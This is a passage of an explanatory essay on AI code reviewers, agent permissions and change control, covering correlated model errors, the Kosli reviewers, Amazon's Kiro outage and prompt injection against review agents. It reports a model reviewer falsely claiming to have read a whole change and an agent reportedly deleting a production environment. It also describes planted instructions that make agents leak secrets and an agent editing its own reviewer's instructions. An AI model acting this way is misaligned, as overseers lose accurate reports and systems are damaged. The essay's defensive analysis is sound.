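Models can make the same errors because they learned from similar data or because they have the same information. Copilot's coding agent and its reviewer use the same repository settings to connect to outside sources, such as issue trackers and documentation. If one of these sources is out of date, as the internal wiki was in Amazon's incident, it can mislead both. And if the database's connection limit isn't written anywhere that either model can read, both may accept thirty seconds, even if different companies built them.

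An agent can also change its reviewer's instructions, because Copilot reads the repository's instruction files from the branch under review, and the agent can edit those files in its pull request. A company can't make sure that the reviewer uses a different model from the agent, because GitHub doesn't let customers select the model for Copilot's reviews.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

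*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On a public leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. On another public leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

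This matters for approvals because a reviewer that would have made the author's mistake will probably accept it. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, any wrong answer they shared with the grader was marked right. Graders therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, and some especially overrated those from their own company. For code, *Bias in the Loop* (2026) suggests that such favouritism may also arise because a model prefers a style similar to its own.

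Models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answers, and so were more accurate models, even when from different companies. If the shop replaces both its author and its reviewer with better models, p and q may fall while ρ rises.

Correlated errors also weaken voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. A panel of code reviewers might therefore catch more defects if any one of them could block a merge, but it would also block more good changes.

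Voting did better in an experiment with code. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) revisited Knight and Leveson's classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently, using 69 combinations of agent program, model and programming language. Groups of three programs deciding by majority vote were more reliable on average than single programs. This doesn't contradict the legal result, which compared the vote with the best model rather than the average one.

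### A fresh session or a different model

A company that uses one model for everything can at least start the review in a fresh session, where the reviewer can't see the conversation that produced the change. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, technical writing and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. The measure was F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are correct.

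A fresh session scored 28.6 percent, clearly better than the 21.7 percent for a second review in the original session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1 percent, and its difference from the fresh session could easily be chance.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song had models from other companies review the same Claude-generated material. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, didn't score significantly higher than a fresh session of Claude, but it found partly different errors. Both models found 41 percent of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with 52 percent for two fresh sessions of Claude.

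One review each by Claude and GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent of the planted errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models. Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Claude did on its own.

Song's evidence has serious weaknesses. It comes from a single author, who discarded one run because 92 percent of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The other records of Claude's reviews don't include its raw output. Because the errors were planted, the experiment can't show whether Claude overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

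*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested code review on the models' own mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in Codex, each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each solution without running it and returned it either unchanged or corrected. Hidden tests determined which programs worked.

| Author | Reviewer | Working before review | Repaired | Broken | Working after review |
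|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| Codex | Codex | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude | Codex | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |

Claude repaired 26 of Codex's 33 faulty programs, while Codex repaired 21 of the same 33. Claude was also the better programmer, so its advantage as a reviewer may have had little to do with being a different model. Each model repaired three of Claude's ten faulty programs, which supports this reading. Codex also broke thirteen of Claude's working programs. A reviewer that can only approve or reject programs wouldn't have broken them, but it might have rejected them.

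For these problems, the shop would have done best to let Claude write the code and skip the review. Claude alone solved 91.4 percent at about $0.23 each, whereas Codex with Claude as reviewer solved 89.7 percent at $0.44. But contest problems come with a complete description of what the program should do, unlike most changes at a company.

### How many faults do AI reviewers find?

The most encouraging figures on real pull requests come from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026). The top five findings of Claude Opus 5 covered 79.6 percent of the bugs that people had found before the merge and 64.2 percent of those found afterwards. The second figure is more impressive because those bugs had already got past whatever review the projects did. The average cost was $2.97. People and agents caught partly different bugs, so together they covered more than either did alone.

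The researchers' internal repositories contained fewer bugs that were visible in the changed lines. Diagnosing a bug there more often required knowledge of the business, a wider reading of the code, or evidence from a running system. Ruth's timeout is this kind of bug, because the edited line looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how many connections the database allows.

Other tests produced much lower figures. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the pull requests that had introduced 584 known defects. The best agents detected about a third of the defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1 percent. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested tools including Claude Code, Codex and Devin Review on issues that human reviewers had raised, and they identified only about 40 percent. The tests used different models, bugs and scoring rules, so the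 higher figure for Opus 5 doesn't by itself show how much AI reviewers have improved.

Detection rates also don't show how well a model would decide whether to approve a change. A model that lists one real bug and four imaginary ones has still helped, because Omar can discard the four. But if the model's approval counts toward the merge, its decision to approve or reject has to be correct.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each accepted or rejected 2,180 implementations written by coding agents. The implementations came in pairs, one correct and one wrong, written by the same agent for the same request. Seven lenient reviewers, including all four Claude models, accepted between 77 and 95 percent of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected between 41 and 58 percent of the correct ones. Depending on the model, reviewers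 accepted the correct implementation and rejected the wrong one in only 4 to 19 percent of the pairs.

If a fifth of the shop's changes were faulty and its reviewer were as lenient as these, more than 15 percent of all changes would still be released with a fault. Developers would have to overrule a strict reviewer so often that they might stop reading its objections.

The experiment looked at faults that arise when an agent builds on a mistaken assumption, and the reviewers had only the information the researchers gave them. A human reviewer with the same information could ask the author what the change was for. Copilot can't get an answer through its review comments because, according to GitHub, it doesn't see people's replies to them.

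Jin and Chen (2026) found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that models often reject correct code. They gave five models, including the now dated GPT-4o, more than 1,400 correct and faulty programs with written requirements. The models made more misjudgements when they were also asked for an explanation and a proposed correction. Jin and Chen suggest running tests on both the original program and the model's correction, so that an objection counts only if the two behave differently.

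### The case for a model reviewer

Many changes now get no visible human review, both in open-source projects and at the company that He and colleagues studied. A model can review every change, at any hour, without tiring. GitHub estimates that the AI usage for a review at its default level costs between $0.25 and $5, so a company could afford several reviews of one change, each checking for a different kind of fault.

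Consistency is a more limited advantage. A model can receive the same written standards for every change and has no reason to be lenient with a senior colleague, but its findings vary from one run to the next. In Song's experiment, two fresh sessions of the same model shared only about half of their correct findings.

A model that supplements Omar's review is useful even if it detects only a third of the faults he would miss, provided he doesn't read less carefully because of it. To replace him, it would have to review as well as he does in practice with his current workload. It might manage this for spelling corrections in the documentation. If it replaced him in reviewing the timeout change, one fewer person in the shop would know why the limit is thirty seconds, even if the model was right to approve the change. Auditors would also have to accept the model's approval in place of Omar's.

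### What went wrong with Kosli's reviewers

*Building a Control Framework for the AI SDLC* (Johnston, 2026) describes what happened when the software company Kosli used models to review its own code. The article summarises a talk by Alex Kantor, Kosli's director of technology. Kosli sells compliance software, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that AI review needs more evidence. But most of the failures in the article occurred in Kosli's own system, and the details are specific enough to be useful to others.

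In April 2026 Kosli began using 16 specialist AI reviewers on its production code, for areas such as security, architecture and test quality. Each runs once on Claude and once on Google's Gemini, and a moderator reconciles their results. Kosli's written control was ordinary: a peer other than the author reviews each change, and the team keeps a record. The control depended on four assumptions that nobody had written down, because with human reviewers they were either obvious or too much work to check.

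The team at Kosli had assumed that the reviewer read the whole change. One pull request of 15 files and 715 lines went through six rounds of review, and the later rounds still found problems that had been there from the start. The change had overflowed the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The model had read only about five of the files, but its report stated that it had reviewed everything. Kosli now requires each reviewer to list the passages it has read, with line numbers, and an automated check compares the list with the actual change. The check reveals passages missing from the list, but not whether the model analysed the others well. Companies that let Copilot approve very large pull requests might want a similar record now that GitHub has removed its size limit.

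Kosli had also assumed that the findings would be real, but a review of a one-line configuration change returned twelve invalid findings about code that wasn't in the change. A finding now counts only if it cites a file and line that the team's software can check, and if a second model has confirmed it by reading the file.

Another assumption was that a reviewer given the company's standards would apply them. To test this, the team submitted code with a known risk of cross-site scripting, a weakness that lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser. Six specialist reviewers summarised the code correctly, but none reported the weakness, even though the text they received included the relevant standard. If each reviewer had an even chance of noticing it and their errors were independent, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. They probably either shared a blind spot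 or were all unable to detect this weakness. Kosli now makes its reviewers check the standards one at a time and report a result for each.

The last assumption was that one good reviewer would be enough. Kosli expected the findings of Claude and Gemini to converge, but over two months they overlapped by only a fifth to a third. Kantor considers this an advantage because each model catches some problems the other misses. But false findings would also keep the overlap low, since two models rarely invent the same problem. To know what the second model contributes, Kosli would have to count the real faults that only one of them found.

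Kosli now merges about 155 pull requests a month, up from about 80 a year earlier. Most reviews cost one or two dollars. Johnston writes that code quality has held steady but gives no measure of it. The company has also tried a pipeline in which agents plan a change, write it, submit it to the review panel and fix the problems it finds. A person approves the task at the beginning and decides at the end whether to merge.

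## What remains of separation of duties when an agent uses its requester's permissions?

A reviewer, whether a person or a model, can stop a bad change only if the agent has to wait for the review. Separation of duties is supposed to force that wait by denying whoever writes a change the permission to release it. But many agents run under the account of the person who started them. If that person can change production systems without anyone else's approval, so can the agent.

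### Why two keys are safer than one

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for shared computers. One is separation of privilege, which requires two keys to open a lock, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. When different parties hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to get past the lock. The parties can be people, organisations or programs, as long as they are distinct. A related principle, least privilege, gives every user and program only the permissions the job requires, which limits the damage if something goes wrong.

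Accountants had long divided work for similar reasons, and in 1987 David Clark and David Wilson based a model of computer security on that practice. When a company buys goods, one employee authorises the order, another records the delivery and a third approves the payment. The computer cannot verify that the goods arrived, but if different people make the entries, a false entry is likely to conflict with someone else's. Under the model, nobody who certifies a procedure for changing important data may run it.

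An agent can defeat this kind of cross-check without anyone intending it. If Ruth's agent writes the new timeout, the test for it and the explanation in the pull request, all three may agree only because they have the same source. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that tests provide no independent assurance if the same agent wrote both the tests and the code.

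*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards institute NIST, turns the theory into requirements. AC-5, its control on separation of duties, requires an organisation to document which duties to separate and then set access permissions to match. For example, the people who administer access should not also administer the audit function. A stricter control, dual authorization, requires two authorised individuals to approve certain commands before they run. CM-5(4) applies dual authorization to changes in chosen parts of a system. According to myctrl.tools' page *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, both individuals need the skill to judge whether the change is correct, and both are accountable for it.

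These controls assume that two people are less likely to go wrong together than one is alone. For honest mistakes, the benefit depends on how much Omar's errors differ from Ruth's, just as it does with a model reviewer. If he agrees to whatever she wants, her mistakes get through as often as they would without him.

Requiring two people also makes dishonesty harder, because Ruth can't find an accomplice without revealing her plan to someone who may refuse and report her. NIST suggests rotating the people who give dual authorization, which makes it harder for two of them to keep colluding.

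When an agent uses Ruth's permissions, she doesn't have to persuade it to cooperate, as she would a colleague. If she has made an honest mistake in the task, the agent may act on the mistake.

### The Cost Explorer outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, failed for 13 hours in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had been involved. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes. The agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the resources and settings in which the service ran.

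Two people would normally have had to approve a change Kiro proposed, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, which relayed the same report. But the engineer working with Kiro had broader permissions than lower-ranking employees. Kiro counted as an extension of its operator, so it had a person's permissions and could push the change without approval.

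Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the report, blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and arguing that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It also called the event extremely limited, because it affected one service in one of 39 regions and no customer contacted the company about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before any action, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

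Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that three employees also told the Financial Times that another Amazon tool, Q Developer, was involved in an earlier outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside the cloud division. Amazon was therefore disputing where the second event happened, but its public denial could easily have left readers thinking that there had been none.

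The accounts of the December outage agree more than the headlines suggest. Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved, although it calls this a coincidence, and that the engineer's permissions were too broad. After the outage, it made peer review mandatory for production access, which The Decoder reports had not been required before. That seems to conflict with the report that two people normally approved Kiro's changes, unless the approval rule covered only changes that went through the usual release process. In that case, an engineer with direct access to production could have skipped it.

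Other details rest on the newspaper's anonymous sources. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted a production environment. Amazon's statement calls the interruption brief but does not give its length. Amazon's explanation also does not establish whether Kiro asked for authorisation in this case. The engineer may have agreed to the deletion or turned off the authorisation request, but neither required a second person's agreement.

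Amazon is right that a script or a tired engineer with the same role could have done the same damage. AWS blamed a bug in its automation software for a far more serious outage in October 2025, which lasted 15 hours. But the misconfigured role only made the deletion possible, and somebody or something still had to choose it. A role can be too broad for years without doing any harm if the people who hold it would never delete a live environment to fix a fault. If the newspaper's sources are right, the failure involved both user error and AI error.

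Amazon gave a similar explanation for the one AI-related incident it acknowledged in March 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems had let a user error have "broader impact than it should have", which is roughly what separation of duties exists to prevent.

### What changes when an agent inherits a permission

Suppose the shop has given Ruth a role that lets her delete environments, because she sometimes has to rebuild a broken one at night. Her manager was relying on habits that nobody wrote into the role. Ruth uses the role perhaps three times a year, types one command at a time, reads the warnings, and calls Omar before she deletes anything that customers depend on.

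The role only links an account to a list of permitted actions. When Ruth's agent works through her logged-in session, it can take any action on that list, but it doesn't have her habits. It can run dozens of commands while she is at lunch, and if its task is to fix a faulty service, deleting and rebuilding the service may look like the shortest way. As more developers use agents, more roles are used this way. Gizmodo reports that Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

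The permission system also can't detect that anything has changed. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity that receives permissions and is therefore "the unit of accountability". If Ruth had granted access to a colleague, the system would have recorded a second principal. But her agent uses her session, so every command appears to come from Ruth. They also argue that a system has to check every access, and that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request.

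Letting an agent use its requester's account also weakens monitoring. NIST's catalogue advises organisations to watch accounts for atypical use, such as access at odd hours, because it may reveal an attack in progress. If an agent worked under Ruth's name at three in the morning for a few weeks, little would look atypical for her account, and an intruder using her stolen password would be harder to notice.

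An agent with exactly Ruth's permissions would satisfy some existing rules, such as the NIST control that stops specified software from running with higher privileges than the person who runs it. But it would violate NIST's broader control on least privilege, which covers "processes acting on behalf of users" and allows them only the access necessary for the assigned task. To change a timeout, the agent doesn't need permission to delete anything.

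A company can also limit the permissions an agent inherits by giving engineers fewer standing permissions. If Ruth has no standing permission to delete an environment, her agent can't get it from her. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, and that such access needs peer review whether or not AI is involved.

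### The confused deputy

The Kiro case, as reported, involved no malicious outsider. When there is one, an agent with inherited permissions can become a confused deputy, security researchers' term for a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them.

The name comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy about a compiler on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics, and that directory also held the billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. When one customer named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the system checked only the compiler's permissions.

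Prompt injection makes a coding agent much easier to confuse. OWASP lists issue descriptions, review comments, error messages, release notes and web pages among the places where an attacker can hide an instruction. If Ruth's agent obeys a command that a customer planted in an error message, it does so with all of Ruth's access to the shop's code, even though the customer has none. If the agent then opens a pull request, the record will show Ruth as the author and Omar as the reviewer, although the idea came from the customer.

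Agents that review pull requests automatically are more exposed, because outsiders can send them text directly. OWASP says these agents often have access to an organisation's secrets, such as deployment passwords, and that a malicious pull request can make them leak those secrets or alter the build. OWASP calls this "confused deputy at scale". It also undermines separation of duties, because the author of a change can influence the agent that is supposed to check it.

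Hardy's compiler would have been safe if it had used the customer's own permission to write the customer's file. This remedy is hard to apply to an agent, which can't reliably trace a command to the text that led to it. It is easier to withhold powerful credentials from an agent while it reads strangers' text. OWASP recommends running review agents in isolation, without deployment keys or production secrets.

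### Giving the agent less than its requester has

If the shop gives Ruth's agent its own identity, the logs can distinguish its commands from hers, and an administrator can switch it off without locking her out. But a separate identity does not narrow the agent's permissions. A company in a hurry could copy Ruth's role to the new account, and the agent could still make the same deletion, with the only improvement being a log that attributes it to the agent. When Microsoft's Azure agent uses an administrator's permissions, that administrator's approval is the only check.

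OWASP advises developers to give agents credentials that cover only the current task and then expire, instead of their own long-lived ones. For the timeout, Ruth's agent could receive a token, a piece of data that proves what its holder may do, allowing it to read the order service's code and write to one new branch for an hour. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, that agent should get an even narrower token. The cloud platform would then reject any command to delete the environment, whether it came from a bad decision or a planted instruction.

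The shop has to know in advance what access the task requires, which is often impossible. An agent looking for the cause of a slow database may need logs, settings and two other services nobody had thought of. If it keeps failing for lack of permission, Ruth will be tempted to give it full access. Short-lived permissions don't solve this either, since an agent can delete an environment in its first minute. Scoping errors also occur well before an agent starts work. TechTarget reports that in 2025 somebody planted a malicious prompt in the Amazon Q extension for the VS Code editor. AWS traced the incident to an "inappropriately scoped GitHub token".

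Separation of duties requires different parties to hold the rights to propose, approve and deploy. At the shop, the agent could propose changes, Omar could approve them, and a release service could deploy only the revision he approved. This works only if nobody can bypass it. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a user called O'Hara. To find out whether he could ever read a file, one has to check his access to the file, whether he can change the list of people with access, and whether he can change who may edit that list. An agent that can assign access rights, as Microsoft's can with enough permissions, could give itself the right to deploy.

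Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, may be weaker than it sounds if the peer approves access rather than specific commands. If Omar approves Ruth's access to production for the afternoon, her agent could run a hundred commands under that one approval. If he has to approve each destructive command, he decides about the deletion itself, as in NIST's dual authorization. NIST also asks organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. A company with an outage has a milder version of that problem. It could let an agent restart a service alone, because a restart rarely destroys anything, and require two people for deletions.

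An agent's sponsor should also keep the agent's permissions up to date and withdraw them when the work ends. OWASP calls for a human owner for every AI-generated change, and NIST's catalogue includes a control for disabling accounts that no longer belong to a user. However, naming Ruth as sponsor does not add a second party to a change she requested.

### NIST's unfinished work on agents

Official guidance on these adaptations is at an early stage. In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a draft concept paper for a possible project on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes adapting existing standards such as OAuth, which many websites use to give one service limited access to another. One of its three example uses is agents that develop and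 deploy software. The project would focus on agents inside an organisation and exclude those from untrusted outside sources.

Much of the paper by Booth and colleagues consists of questions. They ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to handle delegation when it acts on someone's behalf. They also ask how to tie an agent's identity to a human's, so that a log can show who authorised what. Companies already have to answer these questions in some way whenever they let an agent deploy code.

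*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference session in November 2026, reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. That month NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence") offered a summary of the comments and still listed the project as soliciting more. The project is intended to produce a practice guide with worked examples from NIST's laboratories. A separate NIST project, proposed in August 2025, would adapt the existing catalogue of controls through overlays, which are selections of controls tailored to particular uses, including single-agent and multi-agent systems.

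In one of the responses, Project Navi, a small company, proposed a stricter design that would divide a software-development agent's work among three isolated containers. The agent, treated as untrusted, would run in one, a hardened broker in another, and a privileged runner in the third, so the agent would never need to hold the powerful credentials itself. This resembles the two-key principle with programs as key holders, but it is a proposal, and the shop would have to trust whoever configured the broker.

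### Do two agents count as two parties?

Ruth decides both what her agent writes and whether to accept it, so counting them as two parties provides no protection against her own dishonesty, however carefully she checks the code. Checking could catch some of the agent's mistakes, if she does it. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning tools, in which 96 percent did not trust AI code to be functionally correct but only 48 percent always checked it before committing.

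A second agent doesn't help with that either if Ruth runs it. She could have one agent propose the deletion and another approve it, each with its own account and perhaps a model from a different company. The log would show two identities, but both tasks would come from her. NIST's rules for dual authorization avoid the problem by requiring two individuals. Saltzer and Schroeder allow programs to hold the two keys, but they make different parties responsible for each key so that one breach of trust isn't enough. Here Ruth would be responsible for both.

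If Ruth and Omar each run an agent, two people control the two keys, so Ruth can't approve her own change by rewording a prompt. But if both agents use the same model, they may miss the same fault, because models tend to share errors, and one planted instruction may mislead both agents. A control in NIST's catalogue covers a comparable case, filters that inspect data passing between secure systems. It counts two filters as independent only if they have different code bases and supporting libraries, and its example is two image filters built with different vendors' software. Two agents using the same model would fail a test like that, even if different people ran them.

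Independent control and independent errors are therefore separate requirements, and a company needs both for two agents to stand in for two people. It could come closest by having its security team run the approving agent on a different model, with a task, settings and credentials that Ruth cannot change. Ruth could then influence the agent's decision only through the text of the change.

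## Can change boards and audit rules cope with agent-made changes?

Some companies require the second approval to come from a group instead of a single colleague. This group, called a change advisory board, decides whether and when a change may go live, and an auditor later checks whether the company followed its own procedure. Both practices developed when people proposed the changes at a pace people could sustain.

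### How a board handles a change

A change reaches the board as a request. For the timeout, Ruth would fill in a form with the new value, the reason, the systems it affects and when she wants it to go live. She or a change manager then rates the risk, usually by how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do. The form also needs a rollback plan, the steps for undoing the change if it goes wrong. Ruth's is to set the limit back to five seconds and restart the service. At the meeting, people from operations, security and the affected parts of the business question her, then authorise, postpone or reject the change.

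Many boards follow ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, which sorts changes into classes:

- A standard change is routine, low-risk and well understood. The organisation authorises the procedure once, and staff can then repeat it without asking again.
- A normal change needs its own assessment and authorisation. In many companies that means a place on the board's agenda.
- An emergency change cannot wait for the next meeting, for instance because a service is down. A smaller group authorises it quickly, and some of the paperwork may follow afterwards.

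ITIL defines a change as anything added, modified or removed that could affect IT services, according to *Speeding Up Software Delivery With Effective Change Management* from ISACA, an association of IT auditors. This includes changes to configuration and access rules. A change board that learns of changes only through pull requests would not know if an agent increased a timeout setting directly on the live service.

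### The evidence on boards before agents

Researchers doubted the value of change boards long before agents added to the boards' workload. The best-known evidence comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), which surveys people who build and run software. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which analysed DORA's surveys from 2014 to 2017. Organisations that required approval from outside the team delivered changes more slowly, released less often and took longer to restore service after a failure. External approval did not correlate with the change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in production.

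The 2019 survey gave a similar result. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports no evidence that a more formal, external review was associated with fewer failed changes. DORA also hypothesized that heavy approval could increase risk, because when every release has to wait for a board, teams save up their work and release it in larger batches, which can break more things at once. The survey data supported this.

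These are correlations between survey answers, so they cannot show that boards caused the delays or failed to prevent faults. Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software and has an interest in the argument, says some companies set up a board after a series of failed deployments. These companies would have started with higher failure rates than others, so if a board brought their rate down to the average, the survey would show no correlation even though the board had helped.

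Forrester's *The New Change Management*, a separate survey, found that sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability, business results or the change failure rate. But effective change management in general correlated strongly with better availability. So the evidence is mainly against making a board review every change, and much less against assessing risk or keeping records.

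Boards also reject very little. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a review by the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, which found that boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed. Some boards rejected no changes in 2019. The regulator questioned whether such boards were effective. A high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean a board is ineffective, though, because staff may withdraw or repair weak proposals before a meeting they expect to be difficult.

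### Two hundred changes in one hour

Suppose the shop's board meets for an hour each week and reviews 20 changes. Each gets three minutes, enough for a short explanation and a question or two. If agents raise the number to 200, each gets 18 seconds. To keep three minutes for each, the board would have to meet for ten hours a week.

Even a smaller increase would be a problem. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew 3.1-fold in a little over two years. The same growth would take the shop's board from 20 changes to 62, leaving less than a minute for each. The board could restore the three minutes by asking teams to combine ten changes into one request, but DORA associates such large batches with failures.

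A weekly meeting also delays changes by an average of three and a half days, if they arrive evenly through the week. In that time, an agent can write many more changes that build on a waiting one, and if the board rejects that one, somebody has to rework all the others.

### What the board loses and what it keeps

The board also loses a way to find out what the author of a change considered, and a longer meeting can't restore it. When Ruth presents a change she wrote herself, a database administrator can ask how many connections the slow queries will hold. If she has never thought about it, the board can see that from her hesitation. If an agent wrote the change, she may know only what she asked for. The agent could answer in her place, but the board couldn't tell whether the number of connections had affected its choice.

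The paperwork also becomes weaker evidence. A detailed risk assessment used to show that somebody had spent time thinking about what could go wrong. An agent can produce one in a minute, along with a rollback plan that nobody has tested. If the agent overlooked a connection limit when it wrote the change, it will probably overlook it in the assessment. Board members also learn over the years whose "low risk" ratings they can trust, but an agent's record may become irrelevant when its provider replaces the model.

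This loss may be smaller than it seems. DORA warns that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications, so boards were probably never good at finding a fault in one line of configuration. Much of the benefit of questioning may have come from authors checking the details beforehand because they expected questions. Ruth can still check an agent's change beforehand, and the board can refuse to discuss any change that a person hasn't checked.

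Other parts of the board's work hardly depend on who wrote the change. DORA still gives boards the job of coordinating teams, helping them improve their process, and weighing business risk against speed. Somebody has to notice the conflict if another team plans to reduce the number of database connections on the night the new timeout goes live. Someone also has to decide whether to change the order service at all in the week of the shop's biggest sale.

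Agents make this coordination harder. Twenty changes form 190 pairs that might conflict, and 200 changes form 19,900. No meeting can discuss that many, but software can compare the affected systems and planned times and send the board only the overlaps. The board would then spend its meeting on conflicts and high-risk changes, which is close to DORA's advice to detect and flag risky changes early.

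### Standard changes as the main adaptation

A company can relieve the board of most of the remaining changes by authorising them in advance. ITIL's standard changes already work this way for people. For example, if the board has approved the procedure for renewing a security certificate, an engineer can follow it at any time.

An agent doesn't fit this arrangement neatly, because it may approach the same task differently each time. The board should therefore authorise a kind of change rather than an agent. It has to define that kind of change by properties that a system outside the agent can check, such as which setting changes and by how much.

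The board could work out a safe range for the timeout. Suppose the database allows 100 connections and four slow queries start every second at busy hours, each holding its connection until the timeout cuts it off. The slow queries then occupy 4 × 5 = 20 connections with a limit of five seconds, 40 with ten seconds, and 120 with thirty. Since other queries also need connections, the board might pre-authorise any value up to ten seconds. A proposal for thirty would go to the board as a normal change. Somebody who knows the connection limit would be needed once, when the board sets the range, instead of every time an agent proposes a new number.

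To qualify, an agent's change should also meet these conditions:

- The release system, not the agent, decides whether the change belongs to the authorised kind.
- The change goes first to a small part of production, and the system restores the old value automatically if errors rise. The team has tested this rollback.
- The limits apply to the total effect. Otherwise an agent could raise the timeout by two seconds a day and reach thirty within a fortnight.
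- The system records each change and suspends the authorisation after a set number of failures.
- A named person owns the definition and reviews it when the database, the agent or its model changes.

A company may also want a trial period before it grants the authorisation. If an agent's changes of one kind fail independently at a rate f, the chance of seeing no failures in n changes is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when f is about 3/n. So 100 changes without a failure rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 3 percent, and it takes 300 to rule out rates above 1 percent. The trial that Microsoft suggests for its Azure agent lasts at most four weeks. At two proposals a day, that yields 56 proposals, and even if none failed, the failure rate could still be about 5 percent. That rate might be acceptable for restarting a service but not for changing payments.

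Accounting guidance contains a similar design. COSO is a committee of American accounting and auditing bodies whose framework many companies use for their internal controls. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that matches transactions and posts the result to the accounts by itself only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. People review everything else. Several parties must approve any change to the threshold, and staff check a sample of postings afterwards. The confidence score is a weak point if it comes from the same model as the match, but the company can at least test it against known results.

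Emergency changes need their own limit. If the database slows down at ten past three, an agent allowed to declare an emergency could bypass the board when nobody is watching. The shop could treat a restart as a standard change and require the on-call engineer to authorise anything else. DORA recommends making the regular process fast and reliable enough to use in emergencies too, which would remove most of the reason for an exception.

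### Does SOC 2 require a person to approve?

A change board can revise its own procedure, but many companies also have to satisfy an auditor. Service companies often give customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines their controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria, and one of them, CC8.1, covers changes.

AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) names "the entity", meaning the company, as the party that authorises, tests, approves and implements changes. The accompanying points of focus, which describe what a good control might include, call for "a process" to approve changes before implementation. The wording does not mention a person, and an auditor need not assess every point of focus separately. A company could argue that automatic approval of a standard change is such a process.

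Another point of focus, authorising changes before development, is harder to satisfy. When Ruth assigns the timeout to an agent, her task can serve as the authorisation. When her routine responds to an alert at night, nobody has authorised that particular change before the agent writes it. The company would have to treat the routine's standing task as the authorisation, and would be in a better position if a second person had approved that task.

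In 2022, the AICPA revised the points of focus in its Trust Services Criteria, but the criteria themselves did not change (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, from the audit firm Wolf & Company, explains that the points of focus now stress separation of duties in changes, so that "no one can approve or test their own work". An agent that writes both the code and its tests conflicts with that principle, as does Copilot if it approves a pull request from Copilot. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* still used the 2022 edition in November 2026.

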